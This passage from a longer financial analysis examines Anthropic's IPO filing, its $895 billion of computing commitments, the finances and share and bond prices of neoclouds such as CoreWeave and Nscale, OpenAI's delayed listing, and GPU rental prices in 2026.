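Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the third-quarter increase, which explains less than half of the slowdown. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary written before the full results came out, argues that Anthropic had a weak quarter compared with OpenAI and other rivals, partly because its models impressed users less. If he is right, some of the missing revenue went to other labs, which also need computing power.

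Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term agreements and a $2.0 billion noncash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. It said the short-term computing cost much more than similar capacity under its long-term contracts. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It would also have broken even if the short-term computing had cost about 11% less.

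The short-term spending is evidence against a glut in mid-2026, because a customer with plenty of available capacity would not pay a premium for more. It is weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030, because a shortage encourages every lab to sign long contracts at once, which can create a surplus if all that capacity opens together.

Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss has little to do with selling AI. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments made up $21.9 billion of it, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic recorded this charge because its valuation rose, as probably happened at Nscale. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 alone was $104 billion. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still held $131 billion, which would be impossible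 if it had paid its reported losses in cash.

The same kind of accounting turned an operating loss at Cerebras into a net profit and a small operating loss at Anthropic into one of the largest quarterly net losses of any company. Comparing their net results would therefore be badly misleading.

Anthropic's finances have improved sharply since 2025, if figures leaked in September are correct. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters, reports a 2025 net loss of $42 billion, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala) puts revenue that year at nearly $4.6 billion and computing costs at $7.33 billion. On those figures, Anthropic took in 63 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in 2025, compared with a little over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026.

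### What $895 billion of commitments means

On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of commitments to suppliers, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It had left the total blank in October, so reporters added up the parts themselves. Forlini counted between $542 billion and $567 billion, and Kahn as much as $750 billion.

EconoTimes reports when the payments fall due. The division below assumes that the first year's $69.8 billion is part of the total through 2030.

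| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | $30 billion |

Of the total, $213.8 billion comes from agreements that Anthropic can end or that will start only if certain conditions are met. The rest, about $682 billion, is firmer. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that set no fixed amount.

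A customer's spending commitments are its suppliers' backlog, or contracted future revenue. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. Its agreements with Nscale, worth up to $44.6 billion, are equal to about 5% of Anthropic's total commitments but 43% of Nscale's contracts. Even when contracts are signed, a supplier's revenue from them depends on its customers' future income.

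The two sides of a contract can also describe the same commitment very differently. The aerospace company SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, disclosed one of their agreements in its prospectus in May 2026. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to a total of $45 billion, but either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If Anthropic gave notice once the full rate applied, it would owe about $3.75 billion more, a twelfth of the $45 billion. By October, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX totaled as much as $120.5 billion, though the later ones may have different terms.

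Adding up suppliers' backlogs can also exaggerate demand. If Microsoft rents chips from Nscale and uses them to supply Anthropic, Nscale and Microsoft can both count a contract for the same computing, even though Anthropic will use it only once.

Anthropic owns very little of this infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. Other companies borrow and build, relying on its promise to pay. Some of its power agreements last 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. If Anthropic cut back, these companies would have to find another use for the sites or absorb the losses.

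### The growth Anthropic needs

Anthropic's computing payments due in the year to September 2027 are slightly larger than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. Its revenue must therefore rise just to cover them, before staff and other costs. To earn two dollars per dollar of these payments, about its recent ratio, Anthropic would need $140 billion in revenue that year. That requires growth of about 31% every quarter, compared with 47% in the third quarter of 2026.

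For the whole period to the end of 2030, which contains 17 quarters, the required growth rate *g* satisfies:

*R* × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)<sup>2</sup> + … + (1 + *g*)<sup>17</sup>] = *m* × $447.5 billion

Here *R* is third-quarter revenue, and *m* is how many dollars Anthropic earns for each dollar it has committed.

| Revenue per dollar committed | Growth per quarter | Growth per year | Annual revenue rate at end of 2030 |
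|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 5% | 20% | $150 billion |
| $1.50 | 9% | 40% | $285 billion |
| $2.00 | 12% | 55% | $440 billion |

The first row leaves nothing for any other cost, so it is the minimum needed to operate without outside money. In the third row, growth is much slower than Anthropic's has been so far, but by 2030 customers would still have to spend more than six times as much with the company as they do now. Falling prices make this harder, because the same revenue then requires more use of the models. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it expects its growth rate to decline.

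A poor year would not make Anthropic default, however. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, before its IPO. If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year and costs other than computing stayed at about $20 billion, close to their second-quarter rate, Anthropic could keep paying until about the middle of 2029 without cancelling anything or raising new money. The greatest danger to its suppliers therefore comes late in the decade, when many of the sites they are now building will have been open for only a year or two.

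Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic itself has. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than it earned in the second quarter alone. Services that charge by use brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Kahn emphasises this mismatch in commitments and reports that Anthropic is offering discounts to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years.

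This kind of mismatch is common. Supermarkets sign long leases although shoppers can leave at any time, which works because thousands of shoppers seldom leave together. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each pay at least $100,000 a year, including about 250 that pay more than $10 million. Customers it already had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much by September. But Anthropic's customers are less independent of one another than shoppers are. Many could switch to a better model in the same month, or cut their AI budgets in the same recession.

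### OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December 2026, six months after it announced its confidential submission. It therefore has no public accounts to compare with Anthropic's, and what is known about its finances comes from executives' remarks, news reports and suppliers' filings.

In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). The article adds that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. If that comparison refers to the second quarter, OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was below $11.6 billion, though this is only an upper limit drawn from a news report, not a figure from OpenAI's accounts.

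In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the company's work on safety (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). In November, its president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 and that most of its revenue now came from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

OpenAI has also found it harder to raise private money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now seeks at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. The new target is still well above the $852 billion valuation CBS News reported in June, so investors have objected to the price but not abandoned the company.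 But the most OpenAI now hopes to raise would only just pay for its contract with Cerebras, and it has other suppliers too. Until OpenAI publishes accounts, its suppliers' shareholders cannot check how much of its spending is covered by revenue from customers.

### The five companies compared

| | Nscale | CoreWeave | Cerebras | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sells | AI computing | AI computing | AI chips and computing | Use of its models | Use of its models |
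| Quarterly revenue | $167 million (Q3 2026, estimate) | $3,661 million (Q3 2026) | $180 million (Q2 2026) | $16,956 million (Q3 2026) | Not public |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 15 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times (full year 2025) | 12 times | Not public |
| Operating result | –$838 million (nine months) | +$207 million | –$146 million (2025) | –$567 million | Not public |
| Net result | –$1,692 million (nine months) | –$709 million | +$238 million (2025) | –$23,291 million | Not public |
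| Largest customer's share of revenue | 52% (first half of 2026) | 30% | 62% (2025) | No single figure; about 250 customers above $10 million a year | Not public |
| Future commitments | Customers owe up to $103.4 billion | Customers owe $132.5 billion | Customers owe $24.6 billion | Customers owe $10.8 billion; it owes suppliers $895.4 billion | It owes Cerebras about $20 billion, among others |

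Of the five companies, only CoreWeave is known to have made an operating profit in its latest results, and only Cerebras has a reported net profit.

Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers more than three times as much as customers have promised to pay Nscale, CoreWeave and Cerebras combined. Most of that money will go to hyperscalers and other large companies. Neoclouds are a minor part of Anthropic's plans, although at least one of them has made Anthropic central to its own.

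### How far neoclouds depend on two AI labs

Anthropic and OpenAI directly account for about half of the $128 billion that customers have promised Nscale and Cerebras. Within that half, OpenAI accounts for most of the money promised to Cerebras, and Anthropic accounts for all of the money promised to Nscale.

CoreWeave's dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to measure, partly because the size of Anthropic's contract is not public. OpenAI's 2025 contracts, worth $15.9 billion, would make up 12% of the latest backlog if CoreWeave had not yet delivered any of that computing. No customer accounts for more than 35% of the backlog, so the two labs together account for at most 70%. Their actual share is probably much lower, because Meta also has large contracts.

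Nscale probably depends on the labs more indirectly than directly. Microsoft, its other main customer, also sells computing to Anthropic. If Anthropic cut back, Microsoft would still owe Nscale for delivered capacity and could pay from its other businesses. Nscale's existing contracts with Microsoft are therefore fairly safe from trouble at the labs, but renewals are not, because Microsoft would need less capacity if the labs bought less from it.

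At its present size, Anthropic could easily pay Nscale the $7.4 billion a year, which is about 11% of its annualised third-quarter revenue. But if Anthropic had to save money, it would probably first cut the contracts that it could leave cheaply, and Nscale's unfinanced site would be easier to drop than capacity already running at Google or Amazon.

The two labs also compete with each other, which gives some protection to a supplier with contracts from both. If customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, total demand for computing might not change, and CoreWeave could lose business from one lab and gain it from the other. Nscale would have no such hedge, because OpenAI has already left both projects it had planned with Nscale. Cerebras would instead suffer if customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

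## What share and bond prices show

Anthropic's suppliers will do well only if Anthropic and a few other customers keep paying them for many years. Investors in the suppliers' shares and bonds are betting on whether that will happen, so prices reflect expectations that accounts and contracts leave out. Prices also move for reasons that have little to do with demand for computing, and several of these reasons coincided in autumn 2026.

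### How shareholders and lenders can disagree

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever a company is worth after paying its debts. A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. The borrower pays fixed interest and returns the original sum on a set date, so bondholders gain almost nothing if the company does far better than expected.

A bond's yield, its annual return at the current price, assumes that the borrower pays on time. For a bond that pays interest *c* each year and repays *F* after *n* years, the yield *y* at price *P* satisfies:

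*P* = *c* ÷ (1 + *y*) + *c* ÷ (1 + *y*)<sup>2</sup> + … + (*c* + *F*) ÷ (1 + *y*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A hypothetical bond pays $9 a year for five years and then repays $100. Someone who buys it for $100 earns 9% a year. If worried holders sell until the price drops to $77, a new buyer earns 16%. The company that issued the bond still pays $9 a year, so the higher yield costs it nothing until it needs to borrow again.

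Shareholders and lenders can react in opposite ways to the same news. Suppose a company owes $100 million and has two plans. A cautious plan makes the business worth $120 million for certain, which leaves $20 million for shareholders. An ambitious plan makes it worth either $260 million or $40 million, with equal chances. Shareholders would get $160 million or nothing, an average of $80 million. Lenders would get an average of $70 million, less than the $100 million they are owed. If the company announced the ambitious plan, its shares should rise and its bonds should fall, even if all its investors agreed about the odds.

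A neocloud that borrows heavily to build has chosen something like the ambitious plan, so its share price and bond yields can both be high. When its share and bond prices both fall, investors have probably either become more pessimistic about the business itself or can earn more elsewhere.

### CoreWeave's shares since the listing

CoreWeave sold shares at $40 in its March 2025 IPO. They traded above $180 that June but briefly fell below the IPO price on 20 November 2026, according to *CoreWeave跌幅一度达10%，跌破40美元的IPO发行价* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

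| Date | Share price | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $40 | IPO |
| June 2025 | above $180 | |
| 13 October 2026 | about $78 | |
| 14 October | about $66 | High inflation figure; CoreWeave bond yields pass 15% |
| 11 November | about $61 | Third-quarter results on 10 November |
| 13 November | $53.13 | Nvidia's chief executive steps down on 12 November |
| 20 November | briefly below $40 | Wider sell-off in technology shares |
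| Late November or early December | $56.93 | Partial recovery |
| 4 December | about $48 | Reports that OpenAI is behind its revenue target |

Some of these prices are calculated from a quoted price and a percentage change. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Plunges 10%* (Prior, 2026) gives a price of $70.37 after a 10% fall on the morning of 14 October, so the previous close was about $78. The price for 11 November is calculated the same way from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Trading Snapshot Shows 16.8% Stock Loss at $50.75* (2026). The mid-November close and the later high come from two articles on the German site FinanzNachrichten, *CoreWeave-Aktie nach -24%* (2026) and *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026). The second article puts the shares 16% below that high after the fall on 4 December.

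CoreWeave's shares recovered only briefly after its results. Wheatley, reporting on the results, wrote that the slide in the share price had stopped, but on 12 November the price dropped by a sixth in early trading, and in the following week it fell by about a quarter. The results do not explain this fall, because it began two days after investors had read them.

CoreWeave's debts help explain why its share price moves so much. The company's third-quarter loss of $709 million came to $1.27 a share, which implies about 558 million shares. At $48 each, they were worth about $27 billion, compared with $46.9 billion of debt in September. If the whole business is worth the sum of the two, about $74 billion, then a 10% fall in its value takes $7.4 billion from shareholders, or 28% of the value of their shares, as long as the debt keeps its value. When the share price fell from $61 to $40 in November,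 the shares lost about a third of their value, but on the same measure the whole business lost only 14%.

A modest cut in investors' estimate of what CoreWeave's data centres will earn would therefore have been enough to bring its share price down to $40, without investors expecting the data centres to stand empty.

### The October sell-off and the 16% yield

On 14 October, CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%, their worst day since February, and its bonds fell for a second day. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found the immediate cause hard to pinpoint. That morning, an unexpectedly high inflation figure had briefly pushed the yield on 10-year US government bonds above 5.30%. Yields came back down by the end of the day but CoreWeave's shares did not recover, so interest rates can only have been part of the reason.

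Two days later, a Reuters story published by KSL, *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*, reported that the yield on CoreWeave's bond due in October 2031 had briefly passed 16% on 15 October. The bond was heading for its fifth straight weekly fall, so lenders had been growing uneasy for weeks before the inflation figure came out. CoreWeave's shares were down more than 15% for the week by the close on 15 October. They appear to have dropped again on Friday, because EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) cites Reuters for a fall of more than 25% over the five trading days.

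Analysts at BCA Research, an investment research firm, told Reuters that CoreWeave had reacted so sharply because it is "a highly indebted play on future data center demand". They considered other technology companies much less sensitive to interest rates. Their explanation is plausible because CoreWeave borrows heavily before it collects rent.

The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default also reached a record that week, at more than 10% of the insured amount per year. That price gives a rough idea of how likely lenders thought a default was. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the insurer would pay the other 60%, and would break even if the chance of default were about 17% a year, or about 60% over five years. But insurers also charge for bearing the risk, so the chance they had in mind was lower. If that charge made up half the price, the chance was about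 35% over five years.

Even the lower figure is high for a company with so much contracted revenue. But a company whose customers all pay in full can still default if its loans fall due and it cannot refinance them at a rate it can afford. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data company PitchBook, told Axios that investors disliked "speculative borrowing that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates".

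CoreWeave's annualised third-quarter interest bill is about 7% of its September debt. If the company had to refinance all of that debt at 16%, it would owe $7.5 billion a year in interest, about half of its annualised revenue. But it could refinance much of the debt at lower rates, because those loans are secured on particular assets.

CoreWeave responded by ruling out new unsecured debt at the parent company while yields stay so high. *CoreWeave rules out new unsecured debt as revenue jumps 168% to $3.66bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has also set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling them all would raise about $1.7 billion at $48 a share, compared with $6.3 billion at $180. A low share price doesn't reduce the cash CoreWeave already has, but it greatly reduces how much the company can raise by selling shares instead of borrowing.

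The loan CoreWeave plans instead, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, is the best clue to what worries lenders. Customer contracts back the loan, so repayment depends mainly on those customers. If investors expected the customers to fail or abandon their contracts, they would demand far more than 7.5%. They appear to trust the customers more than they trust CoreWeave to repay its unsecured debt.

The comparison is less reassuring about long-run demand. If the contracts repay a loan in full, its lenders face little risk from what happens after those contracts end, but investors who hold an unsecured bond until 2031 may depend on renewals. The gap between the two yields could therefore partly reflect fear of a glut around the end of the decade. Lenders may also settle on a different rate.

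Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, gave a simpler explanation in a memo to staff on 14 October, writing of periods when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally". He has an interest in that view, but the size of the swings since then gives it some support.

### Anthropic's debut

Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each but raised the price to $83 because demand was strong. It sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, roughly 27 times what Nscale hoped to raise. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). At the closing price, Anthropic would have received about $14 billion more.

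Reports value the company at either $1.3 trillion or $1.5 trillion, mainly because they use prices from different times of day. It appears to have about 13.4 billion shares, which gives a value of $1.3 trillion at the closing price, nearly $1.5 trillion at the opening price (the figure in a 每日经济新闻 headline) and $1.1 trillion at the IPO price. Including shares promised to staff would give higher figures.

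Major American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day of the debut, and Anthropic's shares fell the next day, according to Associated Press' *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026). The following week, Anthropic's shares dropped as low as $73.85, well below the IPO price. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary that draws on CNBC, reports that they rebounded by almost 16% on 30 November.

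Anthropic's shares rose 8.3% on 3 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), and closed at another record of about $121. The next morning they reached $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market's opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

Anthropic's shares gained 64% between the late-November low and the close on 3 December, adding more than $600 billion to the company's value. Its future earnings over the coming decades are unlikely to have changed that much in under two weeks, so at least one of the two prices was probably far from a sensible estimate.

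One reason for such swings is that Anthropic sold only about 7% of its shares in the IPO. Early investors and staff usually have to wait months before they can sell theirs, so a fairly small number of buyers and sellers set the price for the whole company. Anthropic also joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December, as 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026) reports. Funds that copy the index will have to buy the shares regardless of their price or the company's prospects, and other traders may have bought early to sell to them.

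### Why a lab's shares can rise while a neocloud's fall

By early December, Anthropic's shares had risen about 46% from their IPO price in two weeks, while CoreWeave's had risen about 20% in twenty months. This difference seems odd at first, because Anthropic rents computing power from CoreWeave and similar companies. If investors expect Anthropic to grow enormously, they should also expect it to need more data centres.

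Overbuilding would explain the puzzle. If too many companies build data centres, the price of renting computing capacity falls, which hurts its owners and helps the companies that rent it. Investors who expected both strong demand for AI and a glut of computing would buy Anthropic's shares and sell CoreWeave's. Anthropic has already agreed to pay suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would gain less from lower rents than a lab with few commitments, but it could still pay less for any extra capacity.

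CoreWeave's debt could also explain why investors prefer Anthropic, even without a glut of computing capacity. CoreWeave has to keep borrowing, so rising interest rates hurt it more than Anthropic, which had ample cash even before its IPO. Share prices alone cannot show whether debt or a glut is the reason, so rental prices for computing capacity are a better test.

### Interest rates, Nvidia and OpenAI

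Rising interest rates put downward pressure on most share prices that autumn. When government bonds yield 5%, investors need a return of more than 5% from a risky company. Higher rates also reduce the present value of future profits: $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today at a rate of 5% a year, but only $46 at 8%. This affects companies like CoreWeave and Nscale, whose profits are mostly expected far in the future, more than companies that already earn a lot.

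Nvidia's chips fill most of these data centres. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November and returned on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). He left amid a scandal over his private life, while investigators were looking into the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped 33% to $165.57 when the market opened on the day of his return. That implies a previous close near $124, about half of October's record of $239.24.

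Investors raised the value of Nvidia, the industry's main supplier, by a third on the morning Huang returned, though they had no comparable news about demand for computing. CoreWeave's worst week of November also fell within his eleven-day absence. Its shares may have dropped partly because Nvidia is both its supplier and a large investor in it. November's prices may therefore partly reflect Huang's absence rather than a glut.

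The sell-off on 4 December was more clearly linked to demand. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. CoreWeave, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 12.23%, and Oracle, an American software and cloud company that is building data centres for OpenAI, fell 9.44%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026).

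Neither interest rates nor a general sell-off can explain those falls. Government bond yields fell that day after a weak report on American jobs. An hour before the close, more companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen than fallen, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia is again another possible cause, because a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts came out the same day. But its shares fell by less than 8%, and CoreWeave and Oracle fell further. Those two companies have heavy debts, which would magnify any fall, so the difference is only weak evidence that investors were more worried about OpenAI than about Nvidia.

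### Nscale puts off its listing

Nscale filed publicly on 18 September, less than four weeks before CoreWeave's bonds and shares fell together. In October, prospective investors pushed for a valuation about half what Nscale wanted, and Microsoft left the Loughton project.

*The Telegraph* reported on 10 November that Nscale's executives were considering whether to pause the listing until 2027. The company had reportedly also slowed its hiring. It filed its amended prospectus on 12 November, so it was still keeping the listing possible.

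On 3 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Nscale was now considering listing in the first quarter of 2027. Eastmoney adds that the listing could come sooner. Another article on Eastmoney's site, 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), attributes the delay to enthusiasm for investing in AI infrastructure, which had become unsteady, and to obstacles at Nscale's data-centre projects in Britain, Norway and elsewhere.

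### Why Nscale waited

Weak investor demand for neoclouds explains the timing well. Shares in CoreWeave, the obvious comparison for investors valuing Nscale, fell about 38% between 13 October and 4 December. The table adds each company's debt to the value of its shares, because equally valuable businesses can have very different debts. The last column uses the midpoint of the range that investors wanted in October.

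| | CoreWeave, 4 December | Nscale at $35 billion | Nscale at $17.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares plus debt | $74 billion | $41 billion | $23 billion |
| Multiple of annualised third-quarter revenue | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Value per dollar of contracts | $0.56 | $0.39 | $0.22 |

At $35 billion, Nscale's shares would have been worth more than CoreWeave's, although CoreWeave had 22 times the revenue. A buyer would pay less for each dollar of Nscale's contracts, 22 cents compared with 56 cents for CoreWeave's. Most of Nscale's contracts depend on sites it has not built, and the lower price allows for a large risk that it fails to deliver.

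Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator that Nvidia also backs, hesitated too. Phillips and Peck mention its IPO among a series delayed by mid-October. Firmus had no part in Nscale's troubles at Loughton or in Norway, so its delay suggests an industry-wide problem.

The fall in the wider market is a weaker explanation for Nscale's rethink. Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record on a day when American indexes were at seven-month lows, so investors still had plenty of money for an AI company they wanted to own. Huang's departure and the worst of November's falls came after the rethink was first reported on 10 November, so they cannot have started it, though they may have helped to settle the decision.

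Construction trouble probably mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of weak investor demand. Microsoft had just left Loughton, which gave investors good reason to offer less for the rest of Nscale's plans. Another three or four months would let the company show that its large Texas site is running and earning rent. If construction was the main obstacle, Nscale should be able to list at a better price once that site opens, even if CoreWeave's shares stay low.

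Nscale can easily afford to delay its listing because of the money it has raised privately. It had billions of dollars in cash and had sold convertible notes worth more than the whole planned IPO. Its operating loss averaged $93 million a month over the first nine months of 2026, so a delay from December to March would add about $280 million in losses. But Nscale still has to finance Anthropic's data centre, so it would presumably have listed in 2026 if investors had offered a price it liked.

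Anthropic's own listing has improved one part of Nscale's case to lenders. Anthropic is Nscale's largest customer, and the money it raised would more than cover its computing payments for the year to September 2027. It is now less likely to run short of money before the West Virginia site opens.

A listing in March would also give investors better information. American rules treat September figures as too old for an IPO from mid-February, so Nscale would probably have to publish audited accounts for 2026. Those would be the first audited accounts to cover its rapid growth and would show how much revenue the new sites earned in their first full quarters.

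## Demand for computing: rental prices, use and customers' spending

Rents for AI chips were rising when CoreWeave's shares fell in autumn 2026. Renting Nvidia's B200 chip without a long commitment cost 28% more in November than in May, according to figures from the price-data company Silicon Data in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. A glut of computing should have pushed rents down, which suggests that one did not cause the fall in the shares. Investors may still have feared a glut later in the decade, which rents in 2026 cannot rule out.

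### Rental prices since 2023

Nvidia's A100 chip dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, called Blackwell. The Vera Rubin chips that Nscale plans to install are newer still.

The H100 has the most useful price history. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives prices per chip per hour. The contract column shows the middle half of the prices that providers and customers report for one-year rentals. The composite index averages prices from many cloud companies and marketplaces, with more weight on hyperscalers.

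| Period | One-year H100 contract | H100 composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
| July 2025 | $1.70–2.00 | $2.79 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.83 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

The midpoint of the contract range fell 43% between late 2023 and October 2025, then rose 38% by March 2026. The composite index hardly moved during that rise. Cloud companies usually set a fixed price for on-demand rental, which customers can start and stop at will, and they change that price only occasionally. When demand jumps, the chips sell out before the price rises. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, a shortage that the composite index did not reflect.

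SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it has an interest in an active market. Carmen Li, chief executive of Silicon Data, which also sells price data, described the same reversal in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. Li said rents fell for all chips in 2025, but on-demand rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had risen 15% to 20% in 2026.

By September 2026, rental prices had risen for every GPU generation. The table's prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing, come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Its on-demand list prices from the neocloud Nebius come from 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

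| Chip | Ornn, 7 September | Nebius, before 1 October | Nebius, from 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $3.85 | $4.50 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $7.15 | $8.50 |
| B300 | – | $7.85 | $9.50 |

These figures are less precise than they look. Ornn's H100 price had been $2.69 a month earlier and ranged from the mid-$2 range to more than $3 within 30 days. In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Ornn's $3.28 in September and the $2.74 in October come from sources that measure different things, so they do not show that rents fell.

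On 1 December, the financial-data company S&P Global launched a more standard measure, daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The company will also publish prices per million output tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Investors could then compare the cost of renting chips with the price of their output. But the series has no history yet, and cloud companies and traders still have to adopt it.

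### What rising rents for old chips imply

H100 rental prices rose four years after the chip's launch, even though faster chips were already on sale. This is strong evidence against a glut in 2026, but weaker evidence that old chips will keep their value. 정 attributes the rise to companies that could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips and settled for H100s. Those customers may switch once the newer chips are plentiful.

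Rents for older chips have fallen relative to those for newer ones. The B200 cost $0.28 an hour more to rent than the H200 in November 2025 and $1.80 more by spring 2026, according to a blog post by the investor Tunguz (2026), who considers the widening gap a sign of depreciation. The gap was $2.19 on Ornn's September prices. Silicon Data also found that B200 rents rose much faster than H100 and A100 rents between May and November.

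Prices for contracts of different lengths hint at where the market expects rents to go. Short-term B200 rents rose 28% over those six months, while 12-month contracts rose 22% and 24-month contracts only 14%. If the 12- and 24-month contracts started from about the same hourly price, and the 24-month price is the average of what the market expects for each year, then the implied rent for the second year rose by only about 6% (2 × 14 – 22), compared with 22% for the first.

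By contrast, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from earlier Silicon Data figures that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental in April 2026, because businesses would pay extra to secure future supply. Expectations therefore seem to have shifted towards an easing of the shortage, but not a collapse in rents.

High rents also make Nscale's unfinished contracts safer for now. Its illustrative figures imply about $4.50 per chip per hour, a third below Ornn's September price for the B200, although most of the contracted chips are probably newer. Large, long contracts are usually cheaper than short ones, so the true saving is smaller. Still, a customer that left a delayed Nscale site in autumn 2026 would have struggled to find the same computing for less.

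### How heavily customers use the chips

"Utilisation" can mean the share of a provider's chips that customers are renting, or the share of time that rented chips spend on useful work. Providers rarely publish the first figure, and often only the customer knows the second.

The share of GPUs being rented was very high in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a search for as few as 64 H100 or H200 chips that found half the providers sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were paying $14 an hour for Amazon's spare B200 capacity, which normally sells at a discount because Amazon can take it back at short notice.

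There is much less evidence about how much useful work the rented chips are doing. SemiAnalysis reports that customers with on-demand chips refused to give them up even after prices rose, for fear of not getting them back, and that other customers were subletting parts of their clusters. A company that sublets chips has rented more than it currently needs, and one that holds on to idle chips adds to the shortage without using any more computing. Both would probably release capacity quickly if supply improved, so the shortage could ease faster than the sold-out notices suggest.

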